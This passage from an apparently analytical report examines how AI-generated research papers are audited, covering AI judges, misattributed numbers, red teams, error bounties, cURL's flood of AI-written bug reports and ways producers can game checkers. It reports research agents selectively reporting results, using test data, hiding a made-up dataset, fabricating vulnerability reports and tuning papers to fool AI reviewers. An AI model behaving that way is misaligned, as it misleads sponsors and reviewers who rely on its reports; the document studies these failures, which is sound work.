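The figure of 58 is weak evidence about the best agents. According to the text, the sample covers all nine agents, but the published list of runs covers only seven. It leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that ever cleared the integrity gate. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, was too lenient in 6 of its 12 runs. The other six agents were too lenient in all 52 of theirs.

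In 34 of the 64 runs, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its method had missed its target and performed worse on three further materials, then wrote the paper around those results. That is a failure to complete the task, but a disclosed shortfall is much less worrying for an auditor than a false claim of success.

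Giving agents more time probably wouldn't have helped. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful link between running time and quality within the same agent. Papers from longer runs had lower integrity scores overall, but only because the weaker agents tended to run for longer.

### An AI judge that graded its own papers

GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and was also the agent with the most integrity passes. Language models sometimes favour their own output, so its lead needs independent support. It graded each paper four times and was fairly consistent, with integrity verdicts differing on only 11 of the 135 papers, but this consistency doesn't rule out bias.

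Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts who had written the original papers. They gave each expert three anonymised follow-ups and asked whether each follow-up had met its goal, what its major weaknesses were, and how its quality compared with the original. They then split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the judge had reached the same verdict.

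| Question to the expert | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, of those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| How does its quality compare? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

This does not settle whether the judge favoured itself. The experts read papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none by Astra, and the researchers did not ask them about integrity, the gate on which Astra's lead was largest. The comparison also counts how many of the experts' criticisms the judge shared. A judge that failed every paper on every question would share nearly all of them, so the perfect agreement in the first row is weak evidence that the judge doesn't invent faults.

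As a better test, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Papers by OpenAI's agents again had the fewest integrity faults, followed by those from Anthropic's agents and then open-weight models, so Astra's preference for its own company's work can't fully explain that ranking. Opus 5.5 was more lenient than Astra towards all three groups and most lenient towards Anthropic's papers, but with so few papers, that last difference could easily be due to chance.

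The number of passes changed much more than the ranking. Astra had passed 6 of the 30 papers on integrity. Opus 5.5 passed 12, including 5 of those 6 and 7 of the 24 that Astra had failed. At those rates, about 50 of all 135 papers would pass the integrity gate instead of 21. Most would still fail, though this is a rough projection from a small sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not ask human experts to decide which judge was right about the disputed papers, so the true failure rate is uncertain.

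### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

One agent reported that its new method had a fidelity of 0.9992, a measure of how closely one quantum state matches another. The agent's files do contain the value 0.99920, but as the result of the baseline method that the new one was supposed to be compared with. Alfaqeeh and colleagues call this misattribution, meaning that a reported number exists in the agent's files but belongs to a different experiment, metric or run.

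To find out how common it is, they labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They excluded 45 that were settings rather than results, or that their software had extracted wrongly. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right source, found 47 only in the wrong place, and could not find 6 anywhere in the files.

The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were misattributed. Their results also imply that about a quarter of all reported numbers lacked a proper source, so roughly one reported number in five would be misattributed.

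They conclude that the typical failure is careless reporting and that agents seldom invent results outright. The evidence that invention is rare is weaker than the counts suggest. When the team slightly altered numbers from the papers to make them wrong, about 88 percent still matched something in the agents' files. These files can contain thousands of values, so an invented number would often match one by chance, and the annotators could then label it as misattributed rather than invented. In their sample, 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89 percent) had a match, which is about the rate expected from chance alone.

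One of the published examples looks like a coincidence. An agent reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, and the only match was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. But the team says only a few matches were to unrelated lines like this one, and chance is unlikely to explain why the baseline's fidelity appeared under the new method's name. Misattribution is probably common, but these data can't rule out that some of the 47 numbers were invented.

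Since a simple search accepts nearly any number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks the context. It takes each number in the paper and finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value. It then compares C, the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words in the entry's label and file path:

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|).

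If the sentence has ten such words and the label has six, and they share four, they have 12 different words between them and the score is 4/√(10 × 12), or about 0.37. A log line with 60 words that shares two with the sentence scores only about 0.08. The program repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies a number only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered value.

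The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source. But it certifies only about a third of the numbers that have a proper source, so a sponsor who treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong about most of them.

A language model made the opposite trade-off. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95 percent of the properly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Of the 129 numbers in a test set, 52 passed both methods, and 51 of those were right. A sponsor could automatically accept numbers that pass both and have people check the rest.

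The program also provides evidence about Astra that doesn't depend on any language model's judgment. Across 99 papers, it certified an average of 76 percent of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with between 8 and 17 percent for each of the other agents. (It could check only four of Astra's papers, though, with 113 numbers between them.)

Claude Opus 5.5 was among the low scorers, at 14 percent, although the judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judge's rubric had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the rest, but they haven't tested this.

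### When the original authors are the judges

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used human judges instead of an AI judge in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference submissions and had the researchers who wrote those submissions assess the agents' papers. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the researchers rejected both papers.

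Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. Lee and colleagues also note that the authors graded the agents' attempts only after the papers existed, whereas the scientists in their own benchmark set the criteria in advance. Someone who has already worked on a question may also judge an answer harshly for taking a different approach.

Still, the result fits *Into the Unknown*, where 11 of Astra's papers passed every integrity question but none of its papers met the scientist's bar. An agent can report its work accurately without finding anything useful. A sponsor who pays for clean audits could therefore get many accurately reported papers that no scientist in the field would want.

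### What the working record adds

The judge in *Into the Unknown* could inspect the agents' code and logs, while a journal reviewer usually sees only the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much difference this access makes. They checked two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, using test data in training, picking flattering metrics, and reporting only the best of many results.

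The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen it before. The systems had to develop a program that sorts sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. Inventing the task also let the researchers control the data and set traps.

To detect the use of test data, they secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. With 30 percent reversed, a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 70 percent, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test labels. Neither system had used the test data this way. But Agent Laboratory scored 71 percent in one run after testing on only part of the data, and in another run it made up its own dataset to save time. Neither paper disclosed this.

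To detect selective reporting, the researchers took five candidate results from each project and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They let each system choose which candidate to report. Both systems systematically favoured high test scores, even when the training and validation scores were poor, which inflates the reported result.

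The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy benchmarks more often when it was given the best previous score on each dataset. With those scores, 47 percent of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent without them.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the systems' work for the four faults. The F1 score in the table, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of flagged work that had a fault with the share of faulty work that the auditor flagged.

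| What the auditor saw | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51% | 0.48 |
| The paper, logs and code | 74% | 0.75 |

Suppose that half of 1,000 papers have a fault and that the auditor is equally accurate on faulty and sound papers. Given only the papers, it would catch 255 of the 500 faulty ones and wrongly flag 245 of the sound ones, which is barely better than chance. Given the working record as well, it would catch 370 and wrongly flag 130. The record would roughly halve the number of mistakes, but about a quarter of the auditor's verdicts would still be wrong.

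The logs helped most with checking the choice of benchmarks, metrics and results, and the code helped with finding experiments that did not match their description. These figures come from two systems and 2025 models, and a stronger auditor would probably find more in the same record. It may not find much more in the paper alone, because a paper that describes only one version does not reveal that the agent ran five.

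*Into the Unknown* offers no newer estimate of this gap, because its judge always had the full submission. But the three most common integrity defects it found were all conflicts between the paper and the record, which a reader of the paper alone would rarely notice. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, which found fabricated or invalid results in about 80 percent of its coding-agent tasks.

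Full-record audits can be quick. Producing the 135 papers took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours per paper, and grading them took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per paper. At that speed, a sponsor could have an AI judge audit every paper instead of a random sample.

Getting the records may be harder. The agents knew which files they had to submit, including logs for each run and an account of failed attempts, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files. A sponsor who scored only papers with complete working records would have rejected nearly all of them.

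## Do red teams and paid error bounties find what ordinary review misses?

The AI judges in those audits answered a fixed list of questions about each paper and were not rewarded for finding more faults. An error bounty lets anyone search and pays whoever finds an error. A red team falls between the two. It is a small group hired to look for faults in a piece of work, usually for a fee and sometimes with a bonus for each fault found.

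### Why an opponent might find more

Journal referees are usually unpaid and lose nothing if they miss an error. If they find one, all they get may be a longer argument with the authors. Bounty hunters are paid only when they find an error, so they have a reason to open the data files that a referee would skip.

Confirming one decisive fault is also often much easier than confirming a whole paper. Suppose the analysis behind the claim about text-message reminders has 60 steps, and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking the whole analysis takes ten hours. If a hunter reports that step 41 counts cancelled appointments as kept, the resolver can check that step in ten minutes, then rerun the analysis to see what happens to the six points.

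In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard University published an economics paper that helped to promote austerity in Europe. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* recounts how Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate the paper's results for a class assignment three years later. He found a now-famous error in a crucial spreadsheet, which anyone with the spreadsheet could then check.

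Many weaknesses in a study give a bounty hunter no definite error to claim. A study may have a small sample, a vague questionnaire and an odd choice of control variables. None of these refutes the conclusion, but a referee can reject the paper for all three together. Missing data causes a different problem, because a hunter can't find the wrong number in a file that the producer never supplied.

Disputes over judgement calls are the hardest to settle. Competent analysts often draw different conclusions from the same data, so a bounty hunter could present any dissenting analysis as a refutation.

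An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret. Suppose half of all papers have a serious fault, and hunters who search properly find it 60 percent of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls from 50 to about 29 percent. If nobody searched, it is still 50 percent, and the sponsor sees the same silence in both cases. (Planting known errors is one way to find out whether anyone is looking.)

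### Five critics and one manuscript

In *Bug Bounty Program*, the psychologist Ruben Arslan recalls putting up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his work. He got one submission, which led to a published correction. He then set aside half of a fellowship grant to pay bounties for errors found in his own papers.

In 2020 Arslan served as arbiter in a larger trial. Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a manuscript that was ready to submit to a journal for a red team to criticise. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, describe the rules. Twenty-two people answered a public call, and the organisers drew five at random to cover five areas: the psychology of emotion, study design, statistics, computational reproducibility, and a "wildcard" place for any other skill. Each received $200, three weeks, and full access to the materials, data and code. For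 each unique critical error, the organisers would also donate to the charity GiveWell.

The five critics filed 107 reports. Arslan read them along with the authors' replies and ruled that they contained 18 separate critical issues. He priced a major issue, one that might invalidate the paper's inferences, at $100. Minor problems with rerunning the code were worth $20, and other minor issues $10. The donations came to $660. (The post gives the number of issues as 19 further down, and the total is consistent with either figure.)

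Five of the issues were major: two previously unknown limitations of a key experimental manipulation, a poorly designed and described power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test, and missing information about the sample. Coles and his co-authors had been about to submit the manuscript, but they held it back and began a new study to deal with some of the problems. That is fairly good evidence that the criticism mattered.

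The exercise cost $1,660 in fees and donations, or $332 per major error, not counting the time Arslan and the authors spent on 107 reports. This seems cheap, but the figure comes from a single paper whose authors had invited the criticism. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that such an exercise is feasible.

The trial can't show whether a red team beats ordinary review, because no ordinary referees read the same manuscript. A good referee might well have asked for the missing information about the sample. The critics also had the data and code, which many referees never see, so some of their success may have come from that access rather than from pay or an adversarial role.

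The trial is even weaker evidence for paying by the error. In interviews, the critics said the donations had not motivated them much and they were happy to find faults for a decent fixed fee. Tiago Lubiana, who took the wildcard place, writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* (2020) that the pay was fairly decent and the application simple. Unlike an AI auditor, he also needed permission to criticise, and he says he was excited to have "carte blanche" because scientists frown on even constructive criticism.

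Lakens and Tiokhin also considered making the critics co-authors. But a critic rewarded with a publication has a reason to hold back criticism that would make the paper unpublishable.

### ERROR and the problem of consent

Arslan later helped start ERROR with Ian Hussey and Malte Elson. This standing programme at the University of Bern pays specialists to check highly cited papers, beginning with the social and behavioural sciences. According to a column by Elson quoted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*, reviewers earn a base fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100), plus a bonus that grows with the size of the error, up to 2,500 francs. Authors who agree to the scrutiny get 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions.

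The base fee pays reviewers for searching even when there is nothing to find. A pure bounty would give them a reason to avoid papers that look sound. But paying for every search is expensive. If one paper in 20 had an error serious enough to overturn its conclusion, finding one would cost up to 25,000 francs in base fees and payments to authors, even if reviewers never missed any.

The University of Zurich's *ERЯOR*, the abstract of a talk by Elson, lists two goals for the ERROR programme: to estimate the benefits of paid error detection relative to its costs, and how common different types of error are. Requiring authors' consent makes the second goal harder. Suppose 30 percent of papers contain a serious error, and 60 percent of authors with sound papers agree to take part but only 30 percent of authors with flawed ones do. Reviewers will then find serious errors in at most 18 percent of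 the papers they review. A sponsor of AI-generated research could avoid this bias by refusing to score any paper whose producer doesn't consent to review.

Finding an error does not guarantee a correction either, because a bounty programme cannot make a journal publish one. In ERROR's first case, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack reviewed a paper by Jan Wessel, also a neuroscientist. According to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, the journal's editor decided that no correction was warranted. The editor may have been right, since ERROR expects most papers to contain minor errors and pays for those too.

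### What AI did to cURL's bounty

Nobody appears to run an error bounty or a red-team programme for AI-generated papers yet. The closest evidence comes from software, where companies and projects have long paid outsiders to report bugs that an attacker could exploit. AI now helps to write many of those reports, but there it is checking code written mostly by people.

The best-documented case is cURL, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. In April 2019, it began paying people who reported vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports. cURL's founder, Daniel Stenberg, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, an average of at least $1,150 each, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). For years, a little over 15 percent of submissions were real vulnerabilities,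 but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent.

Many of the new reports were written by AI and made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk from October, Stenberg examines one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session was invented. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* says that seven reports arrived in one 16-hour period and none identified a vulnerability.

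Stenberg tried several filters before the project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that he added a form asking people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned submitters, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

*curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a news roundup, quotes Swedish press coverage in which Stenberg says he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. He had trouble picking these out from the rest, but curl was not giving up on AI itself.

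Stenberg suspects that the bounty explains much of the surge in reports to cURL, but his own figures are mixed. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Submissions to cURL fell sharply after the bounty ended, but the project moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wonders whether people just hadn't found out where to send reports.

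In March the project returned to HackerOne without offering rewards, and the reports came back. By May, when Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate, and they were much better. The table shows how the share of confirmed vulnerabilities changed. The spring 2026 figure comes from daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's April post, *High-Quality Chaos*.

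| Reports to cURL | Cash bounty | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No | About 15–16% |
| 45 findings from one AI scanner, November 2026 | No | 11% |

Report quality collapsed while the bounty was still running and recovered soon after it ended. The likelier explanation is that AI first made reports easy to write and later became good enough to make most of them accurate. The decision to stop paying does not explain why people sent more reports after payments ended. Reporters also get something other than cash. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue, and companies that sell security tools advertise how many they have found.

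### Accurate, numerous and mostly trivial

The invented reports have now almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says the change came in the spring and that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. These reports are typically accurate, though much too long, and often include a working demonstration of the problem.

This has made the workload worse. The project suspended vulnerability reporting for a time in July, and on several days in October Stenberg had about ten new reports, according to his weekly email of 24 October. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. A maintainer can almost immediately dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but an accurate report about a strange combination of settings takes work to understand, even if nobody would ever use those settings together. Several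 people may also run the same tools and report the same thing.

The curl project signed up for OSS-Scanner, a free service from Anthropic that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and in November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed only five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

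Of the 45 findings, 41 identified a real problem, but only five were the vulnerabilities they claimed to be. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered that count somewhat. Even so, 80 percent of the findings were ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43 percent for reports earlier in the year.

The security company AISLE had a much better record. According to its press release (2026), the project judged 28 of the 29 findings AISLE submitted in August to be valid, and AISLE's findings accounted for 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in the October release. These are a vendor's own claims, but the press release also quotes Stenberg crediting "a team of skilled humans" behind the findings. Somebody has to separate important findings from trivial ones, and AISLE seems to do more of this before it files a report.

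cURL can't ignore minor findings. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that if the project refuses to register a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it. Ignoring all AI reports would be dangerous, since Anthropic had recently found a high-severity vulnerability. Since 26 October the project has therefore handled all low- and medium-severity reports in public, where volunteers can help assess them. It also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, the same number as arXiv's monthly limit on new papers.

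By 5 December the project had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for publication. Another 25 low-severity findings had arrived from OSS-Scanner that week, and the maintainers put them all off until after the next release.

A bounty on AI-generated papers would probably attract the same kind of accurate but trivial report. A bounty hunter's agent could find hundreds of faults as small as a paper reporting ten repeat runs when there were nine, and present each as a refutation. A sponsor who wants to know whether a claim holds up would have to pay only when correcting the fault changes the conclusion, and someone would still have to check whether it does.

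### When is a report worth filing?

Suppose a sponsor offers a bounty B for a confirmed error. A reporter spends c on finding and writing up a possible error, and puts down a deposit d. If the report is right, the sponsor pays the bounty and returns the deposit; otherwise the sponsor keeps the deposit. If the report has a chance p of being right, the reporter's expected profit is

pB − (1 − p)d − c.

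A reporter who cares only about average profit will therefore file whenever

p > (c + d)/(B + d).

The table applies this to a $1,000 bounty. One reporter uses an AI agent that produces a report for $1, and the other does $400 worth of careful work by hand. The sponsor spends $50 on triage, which means reading each report and deciding whether it is right.

| Cost of a report | Deposit | Lowest chance worth filing | Reports per valid finding at that chance | Triage per valid finding |
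|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | None | 0.1% | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| $1 | $100 | 9.2% | 10.9 | $545 |
| $400 | None | 40% | 2.5 | $125 |
| $400 | $100 | 45.5% | 2.2 | $110 |

When a report took $400 of work, nobody had a reason to submit one for a $1,000 bounty unless it had close to an even chance of being right. If a report takes only $1 of work, submitting reports is profitable even when 998 out of 1,000 are wrong. The bounty is the same, but separating each valid report from the invalid ones can now cost the sponsor 50 times as much as the bounty. This fits what happened to cURL in 2025, when the quality of reports fell even though the programme had been running since 2019.

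The $50,000 figure assumes reports that are only just worth filing, and most reporters will have better ones. Just under 5 percent of cURL's reports in 2025 were valid, so each valid finding took a little over 20 reports, or about $1,000 of triage at $50 per report. But $50 is optimistic for reports that take hours or days to check. At $400 per report, the same finding would cost more than $8,000.

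A $100 deposit cuts the worst case from $50,000 to $545 and raises the careful reporter's threshold only from 40 to 45.5 percent. At the threshold, the cheap reporter loses about ten deposits for every success, so the sponsor collects $989, which more than covers the triage. But the sponsor also has an incentive to reject valid reports, since each wrongful rejection lets it keep $100 and save $1,000. Someone with no financial stake should therefore make the ruling, as Arslan did in the Red Team Challenge.

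Cutting the bounty is a worse remedy. With a $50 bounty and no deposit, the AI-assisted reporter still files any report with more than a 2 percent chance of being right, so triage can cost $2,500 per valid finding. The careful reporter can't earn back $400 of work and leaves, unless they have a reason other than money to stay.

A deposit works less well against reports that are true but trivial. If OSS-Scanner's 45 findings had competed for this bounty, 11.1 percent would have won. That is just above the 9.2 percent needed to break even with a $100 deposit on each, so filing them all would have been profitable. The deposit would have to be about $124 to make the average finding unprofitable. But these figures assume that the sponsor also keeps the deposits on the 36 genuine bugs, which the project wanted to know about. If the sponsor kept the $100 deposit only for the four findings that were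 not bugs or were completely wrong, the reporter would make about $101 per finding, and the deposit would hardly deter anyone.

### Whom a deposit shuts out

Stenberg considered charging reporters a small fee and decided against it. International payments are complicated and people dispute charges, which would create more work for the maintainers. A fee would also keep out some people who find real problems.

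The same people would struggle to pay a refundable deposit. With a $100 deposit and a 50 percent chance of winning a $1,000 bounty, a student would gain $450 on average, before counting the work, but may not have $100 to lose or a way to send it from abroad. A company running thousands of agents can treat lost deposits as a business expense. The deposit therefore favors people with money as well as people with good evidence. A long wait for the ruling makes this worse, because each pending report ties up another $100.

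It also deters people who have good evidence but don't trust the resolver. A reporter who is certain of an error, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the resolver will call it a matter of judgement, expects only a 40 percent chance of being paid. That is still well above the 9.2 percent threshold if the work is already done, but few people would like losing $100 in a dispute with a famous author.

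Letting everyone file one report without a deposit would help newcomers, but anyone who can open new accounts could keep filing free reports. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to verify identities, which costs money and deters people who want to criticise a powerful colleague anonymously. Waiving the deposit for people with a good record is safer, but it wouldn't help someone like Herndon, who was a student doing a class assignment when he opened the spreadsheet.

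## How can an AI producer pass the check without being right?

A bounty hunter whose agent writes reports for $1 each can make money even if almost all of them are wrong. A producer can do the same with papers, since another attempt costs very little and only one has to pass.

### Submitting the best of many

Suppose a checker wrongly passes 10 percent of false papers. A producer has an agent study a false claim 20 times, starting fresh each time, and submits the version the checker rates highest. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The producer doesn't have to lie, and may sincerely think the version that passed was the most careful one.

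The table shows how this affects a checker that passes 80 percent of true papers and 10 percent of false ones. It assumes that half of all claims are true and that every producer makes the same number of attempts.

| Attempts per claim | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Share of passed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 83% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 41% | 71% |
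| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% | 53% |

After 20 attempts, a claim that passes is barely more likely to be true than it was before the check, when the chance was one half. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes on different versions are independent. A checker that always spots the same fault will reject all 20 versions, so repeated attempts probably do less damage in practice.

A limit of two attempts would bring the 88 percent down to 19, but it would apply only to submissions, not to private tests. If the checker is a language model that anyone can run, the producer can test 20 versions on a private copy and submit one that passes as a first attempt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes the same problem with preregistration, in which researchers file their analysis plan before they see the results. Preregistration does little to restrain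 someone who studies the output of a released model, because they can run the analysis first and file the plan afterwards. The proposed remedy is to file a plan for the next model, which nobody can run yet.

Disclosing the result of every attempt works better. A false claim would pass about two times in 20 and a true one about 16 times, so the checker could easily tell them apart. If the producer disclosed only the number of attempts, the checker could wrongly pass only about 0.5 percent of false papers on each attempt to keep a false claim's overall chance of passing at 10 percent, and few checkers are that accurate.

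### A hundred analyses for $1.68

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show how easily selection gets past reviewers. They gave AI agents real survey data and disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief about the answer. The instructions were otherwise identical, telling agents to analyse the data rigorously without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

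Agents with opposite beliefs began with nearly identical results. The gap grew as they chose what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection to attitudes, the agents still reported results that favoured their beliefs, though the gap was less than half as large.

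An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86 percent of the 160 reports. Human experts judged a sample of 40, and for 78 percent of those, most of the experts agreed. The AI reviewer and the experts saw a summary about as detailed as a typical published paper, without the other 99 analyses. The 86 percent is also somewhat inflated, because the agents had revised their reports in response to criticism before the final verdict.

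A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 runs would cost about $34.

The agents in this experiment had a stated belief to defend, but Luo and colleagues found that the AI Scientist v2 chose results by their test scores without one. When they reversed the test scores of five candidate results, it picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49 percent of the time. It had never picked that candidate when the test scores were in their original order. It could do this because the part of the program that chooses what to report could see the test scores. Lee and colleagues found a related fault in 23 of their 135 AI-written papers, where the agent had used data reserved for the final test while it was still developing its method.

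People also ask AI agents directly to look for favourable results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company's agent that helps staff test product changes. Some users asked whether their change had a significant effect in any seven-day period, of which a four-week experiment contains 22. In several sessions, the agent itself recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests.

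### Comparing a claim with the analyses nobody reported

Miao and colleagues also propose a way to use a complete log of attempts. Their m-value measures how extreme a reported result is among all the defensible analyses of the same data. If t is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more).

Suppose agents run 4,000 sound analyses of the data on text-message reminders and only 30 produce an effect as large as the paper's. The m-value is 2 × 30/4,000, or 0.015, which suggests that somebody picked an unusual analysis. A p-value can't show this, because it is calculated from the chosen analysis alone.

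For the immigration question, the agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed review. About 71 percent found a negative effect and the rest a positive one, and many on both sides were statistically significant. The researchers compared the human teams' results with this collection and found that 13.5 percent of the human results had an m-value below 0.05, rather than the 5 percent expected if people had picked analyses at random. Among the statistically significant human results, 40 percent had an m-value that low.

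Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It may also mean that people and agents prefer different methods, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents never tried. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove selective reporting.

The whole collection cost about $100, roughly 60 times as much as one producer's run. A sponsor can reuse it for every claim about the same question and data, but an AI-generated paper may well be the only one on its question.

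### Writing for the forecaster

Selection works even if the producer doesn't know how the checker decides, but a producer that knows can adjust the paper directly. The systems that forecast replication rely on reported statistics, the text and details about the authors, and an agent can change much of that without changing whether the claim is true.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In a simplified version, the checker announces a rule f, where f(y) is 1 if a paper with features y passes and 0 if it fails. A producer whose paper has features x can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). If a pass is worth v, the producer chooses y to maximise

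v × f(y) − c(x, y).

The producer therefore changes the paper whenever reaching the pass mark costs less than v. A checker that expects this can allow for it by raising the mark. For example, suppose that unaltered papers scoring 70 or more out of 100 usually replicate, a pass is worth $1,000, and each extra point costs $100. With a pass mark of 70, producers will pay to raise any paper that starts above 60. With a mark of 80, it is only worth paying for papers that start at 70 or more, so the check again passes the papers that usually replicate. However, honest producers whose papers start between 70 and 80 must now spend up to $1,000 to pass.

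This solution depends on the cost of tuning. If an agent can raise a paper's score by one point for $1, it can take a paper from zero to 100 for $100, and no pass mark will separate good papers from bad ones.

An AI producer can now cheaply tune even the p-value, the most informative clue in human papers. Getting a p-value below 0.005 used to take a large effect, a lot of data or a great deal of patience. An agent that tests unrelated effects, none of them real, will get a p-value that low about once in every 200 tests. At Miao and colleagues' cost of $0.016 per analysis, 200 tests cost $3.20. A forecaster trained on human papers would still treat the result as strong evidence.

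Chakravorti and colleagues built trading programs that buy shares in papers that resemble past replications, and these programs have the same weakness. The training data are public, so an AI producer could work out which features its paper shares with studies that replicated and revise the draft until it resembles them. Chakravorti and colleagues also describe a model that estimated the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology articles from their text, which is the easiest thing for a language model to change.

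Some features are harder to adjust than others. An agent can easily write in a careful tone, and doing so involves no false statement that an auditor could find. A sample of 20,000 real patients is expensive, and if an agent only claims to have one, an auditor can ask for the records.

Nobody seems to have tested a replication forecaster on papers written to score well on it. The nearest evidence comes from AI reviewers, which also judge papers largely from the manuscript. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI-review scores by an average of 0.45 points. Retraining the checker on rewritten papers would help until producers adapted again. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) analyses AI research and AI review as a game in which both adapt and the gap between a good review and a sound paper can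 persist.

### Claiming less

A producer can also earn a high confidence score honestly, by choosing a claim that is bound to replicate. Consider two invented claims about appointment reminders:

- **Claim A**: patients who receive a reminder are more likely to recall being reminded than patients who don't.
- **Claim B**: a reminder that mentions what a missed appointment costs the clinic cuts missed appointments by a quarter, compared with an ordinary reminder.

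Suppose claim A has a 98 percent chance of replicating but is worth nothing. Claim B has a 35 percent chance and, if true, would save a group of clinics $200,000 a year. The sponsor pays $1,000 times the confidence score.

| | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Payment to the producer | $980 | $350 |
| Average yearly saving, allowing for the chance that it is false | $0 | $70,000 |
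| Best possible expected Brier score for a forecaster | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The producer earns almost three times as much for the useless claim, which is also easier to study. Forecasters also get much better Brier scores on claims whose outcome is never in doubt (last row), so a sponsor who fills the programme with trivial claims will seem to have excellent forecasters.

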